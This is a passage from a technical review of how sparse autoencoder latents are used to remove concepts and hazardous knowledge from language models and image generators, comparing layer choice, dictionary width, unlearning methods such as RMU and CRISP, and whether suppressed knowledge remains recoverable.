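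They then trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and estimated the right L0 to be about 200 to 250. Sparse probing also worked best near the L0 below which the similarity rose sharply. Most of the open autoencoders they surveyed for various models had an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, many editing experiments have used dictionaries whose latents mix correlated concepts.

The estimate is approximate. In some layers, the similarity is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the estimate is better for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. Sparse probing tests how well latents detect a concept, not how well they can be used to remove it. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. In Gemma, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, which suggests that the setting was too low for some and too high for others.

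### Whether the experiments on width really conflict

Hatua and colleagues used ReLU autoencoders, one of the two types for which SCR also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so the two experiments' results are consistent for that type. They conflict mainly if one expects the ReLU result to hold for other types.

Language model size doesn't explain the rest of the difference. Hatua and colleagues saw gains in models with 774 million and about 1 billion parameters, but SCR worsened as the Gemma Scope dictionaries got wider in models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

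The kind of target may matter more, although this is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. A latent for elephants makes it easier to remove elephants but harder to remove animals in general. *SAEBench* tests broad concepts such as gender, sentiment and first letters, which a wide dictionary is likely to split across several latents. A single author is a much narrower target, but Hatua and colleagues' autoencoders were not trained on the authors to be forgotten, so they are very unlikely to have learned a latent for any of them. At best, they had fine-grained latents for details that those authors shared with others, such as a genre or a birthplace. Hatua and colleagues also suppressed at least 50 latents, which makes splitting less of a problem than it is with 20.

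The evidence against wide dictionaries is also weaker than it first appears. SCR and TPP both failed basic checks in Chanin's 2026 audit, so a fall in either score may not mean that concepts are less separate. The case that wide dictionaries scatter broad concepts therefore rests mainly on absorption, which the audit didn't cover and which theory independently predicts will get worse with width.

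Sparsity may account for some of the remaining conflict. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, a dictionary with only 25 latents for the 50 concepts had a best L0 of 7.6 instead of 11, because it could represent fewer of the concepts present. If the best L0 also rises with width in language models, comparing widths at equal L0 puts wider dictionaries at a disadvantage. *SAEBench* averaged over L0 values from 40 to 200, nearly all of them below the estimated best L0 of 200 to 250 for the same layer. Hatua and colleagues may have given wider dictionaries an advantage by penalizing activity less as width increased. Some of the harm in *SAEBench* and some of the benefit in Hatua and colleagues' experiment could then come from L0 rather than width. Testing this would require choosing the best L0 for each width and then comparing edits that remove the same amount of the target.

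## Differences between layers

Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, so an editor has to choose which layer to edit as well as which latents to switch off. A common account of what each layer does is fairly accurate, but so far it has been a poor guide to where removal works. In this account, early layers mostly represent which token is present, middle layers combine tokens into more abstract meanings, and late layers prepare the next token. This suggests editing the middle layers, because an early edit to remove "French" would have to deal with thousands of separate French words, and a late one would come after other parts of the model had already used the concept.

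### What changes with depth

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) uses this structure to trace where latents in Gemma-2-2B come from. For each active latent in the residual stream, it finds the latents with the most similar decoder directions in the dictionaries for the previous layer, the current layer's attention output and the current layer's MLP output. It treats any match that is also active as a source.

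In layers 0 to 5, the sources of latents were often unclear. The pattern was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After that, a growing share of latents came from the previous layer, and after layer 18 the MLPs introduced fewer new ones. This fits the idea that a model forms most of its concepts in the first two thirds of its layers and then carries them through the remaining layers. But an unclear source may also mean that two separately trained dictionaries divided the same concept differently.

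Meanings that depend on context seem to become clearer in deeper layers. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested words such as "space", which can mean outer space or a gap between teeth. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences, half using the word in the same sense and half in different senses, and checked whether the word's most active latent was the same in both sentences. Specificity is the share of different-sense pairs in which the most active latent differed. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, specificity improved from about layer 6, even though reconstruction error and L0 rose with depth.

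This test is much easier to pass than a removal test. Suppose "space" activates latent A at 5 in a sentence about astronauts and latent B at 5 in one about teeth. The dictionary passes because the most active latents differ. But if ten more latents for outer space fire at 4 in the first sentence, switching off A leaves most of the concept in place. A might also fire on every mention of aircraft, and the test wouldn't detect that. The test therefore measures neither completeness nor isolation. Minegishi and colleagues found that a randomly activating autoencoder reaches the highest possible specificity, since its most active latent almost always differs between the two sentences. They recommend using the score alongside others, but their main comparison of layers uses specificity alone.

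### Switching off single words at every depth

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, switched latents off at nearly every layer of five models. They chose latents that stand for a single token, because it is clear what such a latent should represent. To find them, they compared each decoder direction with the model's token embeddings and kept the latents that matched one token much better than any other.

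They then subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of text, leaving the reconstruction error in place. They measured the change in the token's logit, the raw score the model gives it as the next token, and compared this with the effect of removing a random latent of similar strength.

| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with a significant effect | Latents whose token kept its rank |
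|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

Removal lowered the logit significantly in 178 of the 208 cases, and the effect grew with depth. With Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. In Gemma-3-1B, the drops were 0.010 and 0.043. Most of these effects were small. A logit change of 0.1 shifts the token's odds by about a tenth, and only 13 percent of the latents for ordinary nouns had a larger effect than that, compared with 58 percent of the latents for digits.

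The measure also favours late layers because it records how strongly the model predicts a token again immediately after reading it, and a latent near the output can affect that score almost directly. It is a poor measure of how much the model relies on the token to interpret the rest of the text.

Removing latents from early layers caused more total disruption in the layers that followed than removing them from late layers. Cho and colleagues measured this by decoding each later layer's activation as if it were the last layer's. The total disruption was 4 to 16 times larger for latents in the first quarter of the layers than for those in the last quarter. But in a model with 26 layers, an early layer has on average about nine times as many layers after it as a late one. Much of the difference may therefore come from the number of layers counted rather than a larger effect on each.

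The last column of the table shows how often the token stayed within about twice its original rank when the researchers decoded the edited layer itself. They call this "recovery", although no later layer has acted yet. A high figure means the rest of the activation still carried the token, so the latent was incomplete. By this measure, the Llama Scope latents were almost entirely redundant.

It is hard to tell whether the dictionaries or the models cause that difference, because the full-depth tests used Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and the other dictionaries only on Gemma. Within Gemma, BatchTopK latents affected later layers more than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents did for the same 627 tokens. But in a more controlled comparison at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU latents affected the output more than TopK latents did. The activation function alone therefore can't explain how large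 a latent's effects are, and a result for one dictionary may not hold for another at the same layer.

The study also leaves unclear where models represent token identity. In GPT-2 small, 91 percent of the single-token latents were in layer 0, as commonly expected. In Gemma-2-2B, no layer had more than 6 percent. But the search in Gemma could select at most about 1 percent of the latents in each layer, so the selected latents would have been spread fairly evenly across layers regardless of where the model represents tokens.

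### No common best layer for removal

Hatua and colleagues compared layers more directly by repeating their edits targeting fictional authors at every layer of four models. Selectivity varied substantially between layers, but no trend held across all four models. They conclude that anyone editing a model has to search for the right layer in each model and application.

Some of the variation may come from the dictionaries. Ten of the 80 dictionaries tested for Llama failed a quality check, compared with 4 of 358 for the GPT-2 models. The edits also left out the reconstruction error, which Minegishi and colleagues found rises with depth in GPT-2 small. Differences in reconstruction could therefore look like differences in selectivity. The layer results pool all five dictionary sizes, so they could hide a pattern that appears only at some sizes.

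Removing objects worked poorly in the middle of the image generator SDXL-Turbo. This network compresses an image's representation through several "down" blocks to a bottleneck, then expands it through "up" blocks. Baker removed 20 kinds of object at four blocks, using the ESSI method and a reimplementation of Cywiński and Deja's method. The score in the table averages the share of target images that lose the object and the share of other images whose object remains recognisable. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

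| Block edited | ESSI | Cywiński and Deja's method |
|---|---|---|
| Last down block before the bottleneck | 0.911 | 0.960 |
| Bottleneck | 0.714 | 0.811 |
| First up block tested | 0.846 | 0.942 |
| Second up block tested | 0.756 | 0.798 |

Baker chose the edit strengths behind these figures by generating images and checking the results. Each block has its own dictionary, so the bottleneck's low score may reflect a worse dictionary rather than a worse location. Results from a network of this shape are also weak evidence about language models.

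Little other evidence compares layers. Absorption rates in the first-letter study showed no clear pattern by layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained the *SAEBench* autoencoders on only one middle layer of each language model, so the benchmark's findings about width, L0 and autoencoder types may not hold at other layers.

### How a removed concept can return

Cleanly removing a concept at one layer doesn't guarantee that it stops affecting the output, because later layers can get the concept from elsewhere. One source is other positions in the text. Gemma-2-2B, for example, copied a word's first letter to the position of the answer. Image classifiers can also spread evidence over several positions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing a latent only where it was most active had almost no effect on the output, while suppressing it everywhere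 could slightly weaken the classifier's evidence.

Later layers can also rebuild a concept from related ones at the same position. Suppose an edit at one layer removes all of "animal" from an elephant input and leaves "elephant" unchanged, so the amounts of "animal" and "elephant" go from (1, 1) to (0, 1). If a later MLP adds one unit of "animal" whenever it detects "elephant", the layers after it receive (1, 1), the same amounts as before the edit.

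Baker's results include a possible example. ESSI removed the object from only 67.6 percent of the target images when it set the strength of its edits by checking whether a classifier at the edited block still detected the object. For birds, the method chose a strength of zero, which zeroes the latents without pushing them in the opposite direction, so zeroing alone apparently passed this check. But the removal score was 0.51, barely better than doing nothing. Stronger edits, chosen by inspecting generated images, raised it to 0.995. Later blocks or the text prompt may have restored the birds, but the classifier may also have missed information that was still present at the edited block.

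Researchers had seen language models compensate for removed parts before they tried removing latents. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that disabling one attention layer could make another compensate. It also found late MLPs that reduce the score of the model's most likely next token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to a wide range of text and to individual attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Compensation appeared across many later layers, but it was imperfect and varied a lot.

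Some of this apparent repair may be opposition that was there all along, according to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of later neurons and other directions changed. For most of them, the contribution was close to a straight line,

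$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constant $a$ is what the later neuron contributes from other sources. If $\gamma$ is negative, the neuron opposes the signal, and weakening the signal weakens the opposition.

For example, suppose an early neuron adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and a later neuron has $a = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$. In the intact model, the later neuron contributes −1, for a total of 2. When the edit removes the early signal, the later neuron contributes +1, so the total is 1. The score falls by only 1 instead of 3, without the model needing a mechanism to detect the damage or switch on a backup.

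Of the 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the contributions at signal strengths left out of the fit, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. But Ahmad and colleagues selected directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so the share of opposing directions may differ elsewhere. The main experiments covered only one task, and none of the edits used autoencoder latents. If latents behave in the same way, a small change in the output after zeroing one doesn't prove that the latent contributed little.

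### Editing several layers

Editing several layers could remove a concept again if a later layer restores it. If an edit removes a concept from the residual stream at layer 10, the matching latent at layer 11 should be inactive, and zeroing it has no effect unless layer 11 has restored the concept. However, the editor has to find the right latents in every layer's dictionary, and zeroing each additional latent can damage other concepts.

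Laptev and colleagues find these latents by matching decoder directions from layer to layer, then suppress or amplify the whole chain. To check that the matches were causally related, they removed a latent's closest match from an earlier point in the model. The later latent switched off more often than when they removed a random choice from the five closest matches. They also report that editing several latents at once can improve control over the topics a model writes about, which is evidence of steering rather than removal. CRISP, a method for removing knowledge, also acts on latents in several layers, but by fine-tuning the model's weights.

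Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether removing a concept from more layers helps. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated SHIFT, switching off gender latents throughout the model worked only slightly better than switching them off at the embedding alone, but that task was unusually easy. Removing a concept from every layer can also harm the model's predictions, as when erasing parts of speech with LEACE more than doubled LLaMA 7B's prediction error.

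## Removing knowledge from language models

Most attempts to make a language model forget something with a sparse autoencoder use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so a model without the knowledge should get about 25 percent right. Researchers usually check for side effects with parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

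### Biology questions in two Gemma models

Farrell and colleagues began this line of work in October 2024 with the biology questions and two small chat models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. They kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, to be sure it knew the answer. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma-2B. The filter was imperfect, since the model still got 39 of the 172 right in every ordering when the prompt contained only the options.

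They first tested a single latent in the middle of Gemma-2B that fires on text about evolution and natural selection, using one question about a related subject. With the latent clamped to 0, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99, and clamping it to −5 made little difference. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift to one of the wrong answers, which reached more than 0.99 by about −20. Scores on unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall until the clamp value went below −30.

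The edit changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orderings, leaving the model correct about as often as if it had guessed. In the original ordering, however, it chose a wrong answer with near certainty rather than guessing. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying knowledge from replacing it with something false, and they leave open which is easier or more desirable.

Making the model forget more of the WMDP benchmark required clamping more latents. The experiments on Gemma-2-2B clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations on the forget texts move towards a random direction while its activations on other texts change little. Both methods could lower the WMDP score to similar levels. Clamping reduced MMLU scores more than RMU did, but it did less damage to the model's predictions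 on ordinary text.

### Two explanations for the pattern

Incomplete latents would explain why zeroing failed. The evolution latent's activation peaked at about 11 on the biology texts, so zeroing it subtracts at most 11 units of its decoder direction, while clamping it to −20 subtracts up to 31. Where the latent's activation is only 1, zeroing subtracts 1 unit and clamping subtracts 21. As with partial absorption, the larger subtraction can make up for latents the editor missed. But it also disturbs any other concepts that share the clamped latents, and clamping more latents adds to this damage.

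The same pattern could arise if the latents only detect biology and any large enough change to the activations at that moment disrupts the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues tested this by using the chosen latents to decide when to intervene but clamping randomly chosen latents instead. In Gemma-2-2B, this caused much less forgetting and more damage to ordinary text, so the directions mattered. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well. The two experiments also used different dictionaries, layers and methods of choosing latents, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

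### Clamping only when the topic comes up

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* tests latents in Gemma-2-2B both as targets for editing and as detectors. One version clamps five latents for viruses and disease to −300 wherever they exceed a small threshold. The other, "Refusal Clamp", uses ten latents only as detectors. If any of them exceeds 0.05, the method sets a different latent, whose automatic description links it to refusing requests, to −500.

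| Edit | WMDP biology | MMLU, four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Disease latents clamped | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal latent clamped | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The refusal version, which leaves the biology latents unchanged, caused the most forgetting. It probably doesn't work by making the model refuse, since a large negative value should make refusal less likely. When the researchers attacked the edited model with an optimised prompt, it produced gibberish. The refusal version also had the highest score on the paper's combined measure of forgetting and retention, at 0.823 against 0.807 for RMU, but four more wrong answers among the 725 MMLU questions would have erased that lead.

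Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made detection more careful by judging the whole input instead of single tokens. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, has three steps:

1. Average each latent's squared activation on the forget texts and on the retain texts. Keep the latents with the highest ratio between the two (typically the top 5 percent), and from these choose the 10 to 20 that are most active on the forget texts.
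2. For each retain text, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires. Set a threshold that only 5 percent of the retain texts exceed.
3. Calculate the same share for each new input. If it exceeds the threshold, clamp every chosen latent to a large negative value at every token, including tokens where it was inactive. Otherwise, change nothing.

With a threshold of 20 percent, for example, the guardrail leaves a 40-token question unedited if the latents fire at four tokens, whereas the method of Farrell and colleagues would edit those four. If the latents fire at 12 tokens, the guardrail edits all 40.

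The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on questions that the unedited model answered correctly in every ordering, so the unedited model scores 100 percent. For each method, it gives the setting that removed the most knowledge while keeping MMLU at 99 percent or above.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

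Muhamed and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. Without the check on the whole input, their way of choosing latents lowered WMDP accuracy by 8 percent on average compared with the older way, at the same clamping strengths and with similar MMLU scores. Strong clamps removed the biology answers but also damaged MMLU. Adding the check kept MMLU above 99 percent with as much forgetting or more. If the 8 percent means percentage points, better selection accounts for roughly a quarter of the 30-point gap between the two autoencoder methods, and the check accounts for most of the rest. This split is rough because the 8 percent is an average over many settings, while the gap compares the best ones. Cleaner latents account for none of the gap, since the method uses an existing Gemma Scope dictionary.

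The MMLU test was also lenient. For the biology edits, it covered history, geography, computer science and human aging. For the computer security edits, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology, so neither test included the subject the edits were most likely to damage. A model that had lost all its knowledge of biology could have scored well on the first test. The guardrail still beat RMU when the researchers simply searched the latents' descriptions for "biology" and took the top 20. This also suggests the test was lenient, because latents for biology in general can't separate its hazardous parts from its harmless ones.

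A second benchmark, MUSE, gives better evidence of precision. The model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it knew from a fan-written encyclopedia about them. Its score on questions about the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. In a similar test with news articles from a single broadcaster, its score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 on the articles it had to forget and from 26.8 to 25.7 on those it had to keep. The guardrail can evidently distinguish closely related material, but this is still success at detecting material rather than removing knowledge. None of the rival methods classified whole inputs, so it is unclear from the comparison whether an ordinary topic classifier would have done as well.

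### Training the suppression into the weights

Anyone who holds the weights can switch these edits off. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use latents to guide fine-tuning instead, so the finished model runs without an autoencoder. They look for latents at several layers that fire on many more tokens of the forget texts than of the retain texts, then discard those whose total activation is not also much higher on the forget texts. The fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

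- the average activation of the chosen latents on the forget texts
- the squared distance between the new and original models' activations on the retain texts
- the same distance on a few sentences about the general subject, to keep the writing coherent

The side-effect test here is much harder because the "ordinary biology" questions in the table are MMLU's high school and college biology questions, which are closely related to the knowledge being removed.

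| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% |

CRISP preserved far more ordinary biology knowledge than RMU for a similar amount of forgetting. Its advantage was smaller on computer security. CRISP also made Llama's writing about biology less fluent. A language model's fluency rating fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, though RMU lowered it further, to 0.56.

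The latents may explain this precision, but so may other differences between CRISP and RMU. Although both methods penalise changes on the retain texts, CRISP also has a loss for coherence and fine-tunes the model differently. The main experiments include no version that suppresses random latents or plain directions. Some of the chosen latents also respond to unrelated topics. In Gemma, one responds to flowers as well as viral replication, and another to financial crises as well as poisoning. CRISP suppresses them only on the forget texts, which should limit the damage to unrelated knowledge, but the tests didn't include questions about flowers or finance.

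Incomplete latents are a risk for this method too. The training penalizes activation of the chosen latents, and a model could reduce that activation while keeping some of the knowledge in directions those latents don't capture. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in distributed form, and that they have not established how well the method resists attempts to extract it.

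### Comparing chosen latents with random directions

*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) includes the kind of control that CRISP lacks, though for a different edit. Seo and Kim adapted the approach of *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses latents to guide changes to the weights. Their model was LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly filling in partly masked text.

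At each of three layers, they took the decoder directions of the 64 latents that responded most to computer security texts relative to other texts. They then fine-tuned the model to shrink its activations along these directions while preserving its general abilities. For comparison, they did the same with 64 random latents and with 64 random directions from the whole activation space.

| Directions suppressed | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
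|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Chosen latents | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Random directions produced about two thirds as much forgetting as the chosen latents, and random latents nearly four fifths. The chosen latents had the largest effect, so the selection identified something relevant, but they also did the most damage to MMLU. They produced 3.8 points of forgetting per point lost on MMLU, compared with 4.4 for both random directions and random latents. This ratio slightly understates how well the chosen latents performed, because their score on the knowledge being removed was already close to the 25 percent floor. Over a range of strengths, however, they showed no consistent advantage over random directions.

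When Seo and Kim asked the edited models to write out answers to 100 of the security questions, the model with suppressed latents returned nothing for 91 and the model with suppressed random directions for 90. A multiple-choice score near 25 percent can therefore mean that the model barely functions on these questions.

In a later trial with a newly trained dictionary at one layer, the chosen latents outperformed random directions, lowering the security score to 40.2 percent rather than 42.6 percent at almost the same MMLU score. However, they also reduced the share of valid written answers more. Seo and Kim ran this trial only once and designed it after seeing their other results. Their edit also shrinks a direction even when its latent is inactive, so it loses some of the selectivity of latents. The audit is a reason to test other methods against random controls, but it doesn't show that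 CRISP would fail such a test.

### Narrow targets

A general dictionary is likely to have latents for a broad subject such as hazardous biology, but requests to forget one person are harder. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) found that using ordinary latents to remove knowledge of individual invented authors damaged retained knowledge almost as much as the target, although Hatua and colleagues had reported more selective edits on the same benchmark. Zehavi and colleagues also found that replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction did harm even before they removed anything.

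They trace part of the problem to the reconstruction loss. In a simplified account where an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, the loss is

$$\sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$'s contribution and $C_j$ is the share of it that the dictionary captures. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in the background text had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest that remained in the forget texts after removing those background directions. On these figures, capturing 1 percent more of the background would lower the loss over three times as much as capturing the whole target. The loss therefore gives a dictionary little reason to spend a latent on one author, even if the model relies on that author's direction to answer questions.

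### Switching off French

These experiments mostly measure whether a model gives the right answer. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests producing a language separately from understanding it. When the researchers suppressed a single French-specific latent in Gemma 3, the model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU performance remained intact. They conclude that such edits are "shallow, not deep" because they change what the model tends to say without changing its knowledge.

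The edit almost completely removed the model's ability to write in French and affected little else, but it left much of the model's other ability with French intact. It therefore succeeded if the editor wanted only to stop the model writing in French, and failed if the goal was to remove everything the model can do with the language. An earlier paper, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), supports the idea that some latents mainly control the choice of language. Changing one latent at one layer of a Gemma model switched its output from English to another language in up to 90 percent of cases while largely preserving the meaning.

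The French latent probably controls something precisely, but something narrower than its label suggests. That should still worry anyone who chooses latents by their descriptions, because the label "French" leaves unclear whether the latent governs reading, writing or both. The difference matters a great deal for hazardous knowledge, because a model that no longer states a fact unprompted may still be able to use it.

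The result is weaker evidence that switching off latents can never remove a model's knowledge. Choosing a latent that responds only to French excludes representations that French shares with Spanish or English, and comprehension may depend largely on these. Comprehension might also survive because other French latents support it. To distinguish these explanations, one could switch off more and more French latents and check whether the model loses the ability to read French before its Spanish gets worse. If both decline together, the model's representations may be too entangled for any dictionary to remove one language without damaging the other.

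### Suppressed features that remain recoverable

Tests of a model's output can't distinguish a deleted feature from a suppressed one, as *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues for image classifiers. Trying to restore the feature can give better evidence. For example, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned edited models on the WMDP biology questions. The RMU model regained its accuracy quickly, and a model with the guardrail did so only slowly. But the guardrail was still running during these tests, so the result shows that its detector still works after fine-tuning but doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

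Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied restoration in a toy network where they knew exactly where each feature was. The network is an ordinary autoencoder, not a sparse one, that compresses 16 features into four dimensions and rebuilds each with a ReLU output. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same line, so deleting B's direction also deletes A's and more than doubles the error on A. Training the network to keep its B output near zero avoids this damage, and when the encoder was frozen, this training had no effect on A.

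To see whether B was still there, the researchers restored a single number, the constant term of the B output, to its value from before the suppression. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance:

| Encoder during suppression | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Output after suppression | 0.505 |
| Frozen | Output with the constant restored | 0.815 |
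| Trainable | Output with the constant restored | 0.501 |
| Trainable | New linear classifier on the compressed activations | 0.511 |
| Trainable | New decision-tree classifier on the same activations | 0.722 |

With a frozen encoder, B was hidden just below the ReLU threshold, but it was only partly recovered. At a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, the restored output detected B in 36 percent of the inputs that contained it.

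A different repair, taking the absolute value of the suppressed score, also raised the B output, but more for inputs with A alone than for inputs with B alone. Some apparent recoveries of forgotten knowledge in language models could likewise bring back an output without restoring its link to the right inputs. Getting a model to talk about the subject again is little evidence of recovery unless the model also gets the facts right and doesn't produce the same material in response to unrelated prompts.

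When the encoder could also change, B's contribution to the compressed activations shrank to about 1 percent of its former size. Restoring the constant then failed to reveal B, and a linear classifier could not detect it, but decision trees still could. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced the trees' accuracy to chance, so what remained of B was faint. B shrank in the same way when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, because B occurred independently of the other features and could only interfere with their reconstruction.

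The frozen encoder is analogous to clamping while a model runs, and the trainable encoder is analogous to CRISP. The analogy is limited because the toy network contains no sparse autoencoder latents, and restoring the constant requires a saved copy of the earlier value. Samanta and colleagues say that their results don't establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. Their features were also independent, while facts in a language model support one another. For example, knowledge of viruses helps to predict harmless medical text, so continued training on such text may preserve that knowledge instead of gradually removing it.

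## Removing concepts from image generators

Much of the damage from editing an image generator is immediately visible in its images, such as a missing person, a grey blob or a scrap of parachute fabric in an empty sky, whereas damage to a language model can go unnoticed until someone asks a question that exposes it. This makes image generators useful for finding entanglement, but someone has to look at the images because the usual scores miss much of the damage.

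### The SAeUron method

A text-to-image diffusion model has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a network called a U-Net starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. Early versions of the open model Stable Diffusion take about 50 steps, while SDXL-Turbo takes one to four. The U-Net represents the unfinished picture as a grid of activation vectors, one for each patch. Its cross-attention blocks add information from the prompt to each patch's vector.

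Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, attached sparse autoencoders to two of these blocks in Stable Diffusion v1.5. They chose the two by skipping each block in turn. Skipping one degraded objects the most, and skipping the other removed almost all of the style. For each block, they trained a dictionary of 20,480 latents on activations from every denoising step.

The method scores each latent $i$ for a concept $c$ at each step:

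$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the latent's average activation at that step, on images with the concept ($D_c$) or without it ($D_{\neg c}$). For example, a latent that supplies 4 percent of all activity on cat images and 0.5 percent on other images scores 0.035 for "cat". The method uses the single best latent for a style and an average of 1.9 latents for an object. Wherever the activation $z_i$ of a chosen latent exceeds its overall average, the method replaces it with

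$$\gamma\,\mu_i(D_c)\,z_i,$$

where $\gamma$ is a negative number. With $\gamma = -5$ and an average of 0.4, an activation of 0.6 becomes −1.2. This subtracts three times as much of the decoder direction as zeroing the latent would.

The standard test is UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles. Classifiers check whether the target is gone, whether other concepts of the same kind remain, and whether concepts of the other kind remain (styles, if the target is an object). SAeUron scored 96.8, 98.7 and 98.1 percent on these checks when removing styles, but 84.2, 90.1 and 76.8 percent when removing objects. Its average for objects was 83.7 percent, but later papers report averages between 82.3 and 90.0 percent for the same method, so a lead of a few points over SAeUron is weak evidence that another method is better.

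### Concepts that share latents

Removing an object with SAeUron often damaged the picture's style as well, as the 76.8 percent shows. Similar objects also share latents. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) found that cats and dogs had the same most active latent at ten denoising steps.

Some overlap may come from backgrounds, because SAeUron averages activations over whole pictures. If most horses stand in fields, a latent for grass could score well for "horse". To address this, Baker's ESSI uses a segmentation model to outline the object in each picture and ranks latents only by their activity inside the outline. To choose the number of latents, it uses a classifier that compares patches inside the outline with patches outside it in the same pictures, which share a prompt, a style and a background. ESSI's search also generates no trial images and takes thousands of times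 less computation than some alternatives. Text has no such outline, because a sentence about a horse may have no clear boundary between the tokens that carry "horse" and those that don't.

Nudity is harder to remove, because a picture can't show nudity without a person. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) suppresses autoencoder latents to calculate what one block should output without the concept, then fine-tunes the block to produce that output, so the finished model needs no autoencoder. Removing nudity this way sometimes removed the person too.

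Xiahou and colleagues note that their method suppresses nudity without specifying a replacement, whereas some other methods steer the model towards clothed people. The edit hadn't deleted "person" in general, because the model still drew people for other prompts and weaker suppression reduced the problem. The suppressed latents may still carry part of "person", much as an absorbing "elephant" latent carries "animal". Alternatively, the later layers may respond to the loss of nudity by drawing an empty scene. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A language model that stopped mentioning people in some contexts would be much harder to detect.

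### Assigning one latent to each concept

SAEmnesia tries to prevent splitting by using labels. Cassano and colleagues start with a trained dictionary and assign each of the 70 objects and styles to the latent that scores highest for it. They then continue training with an extra loss,

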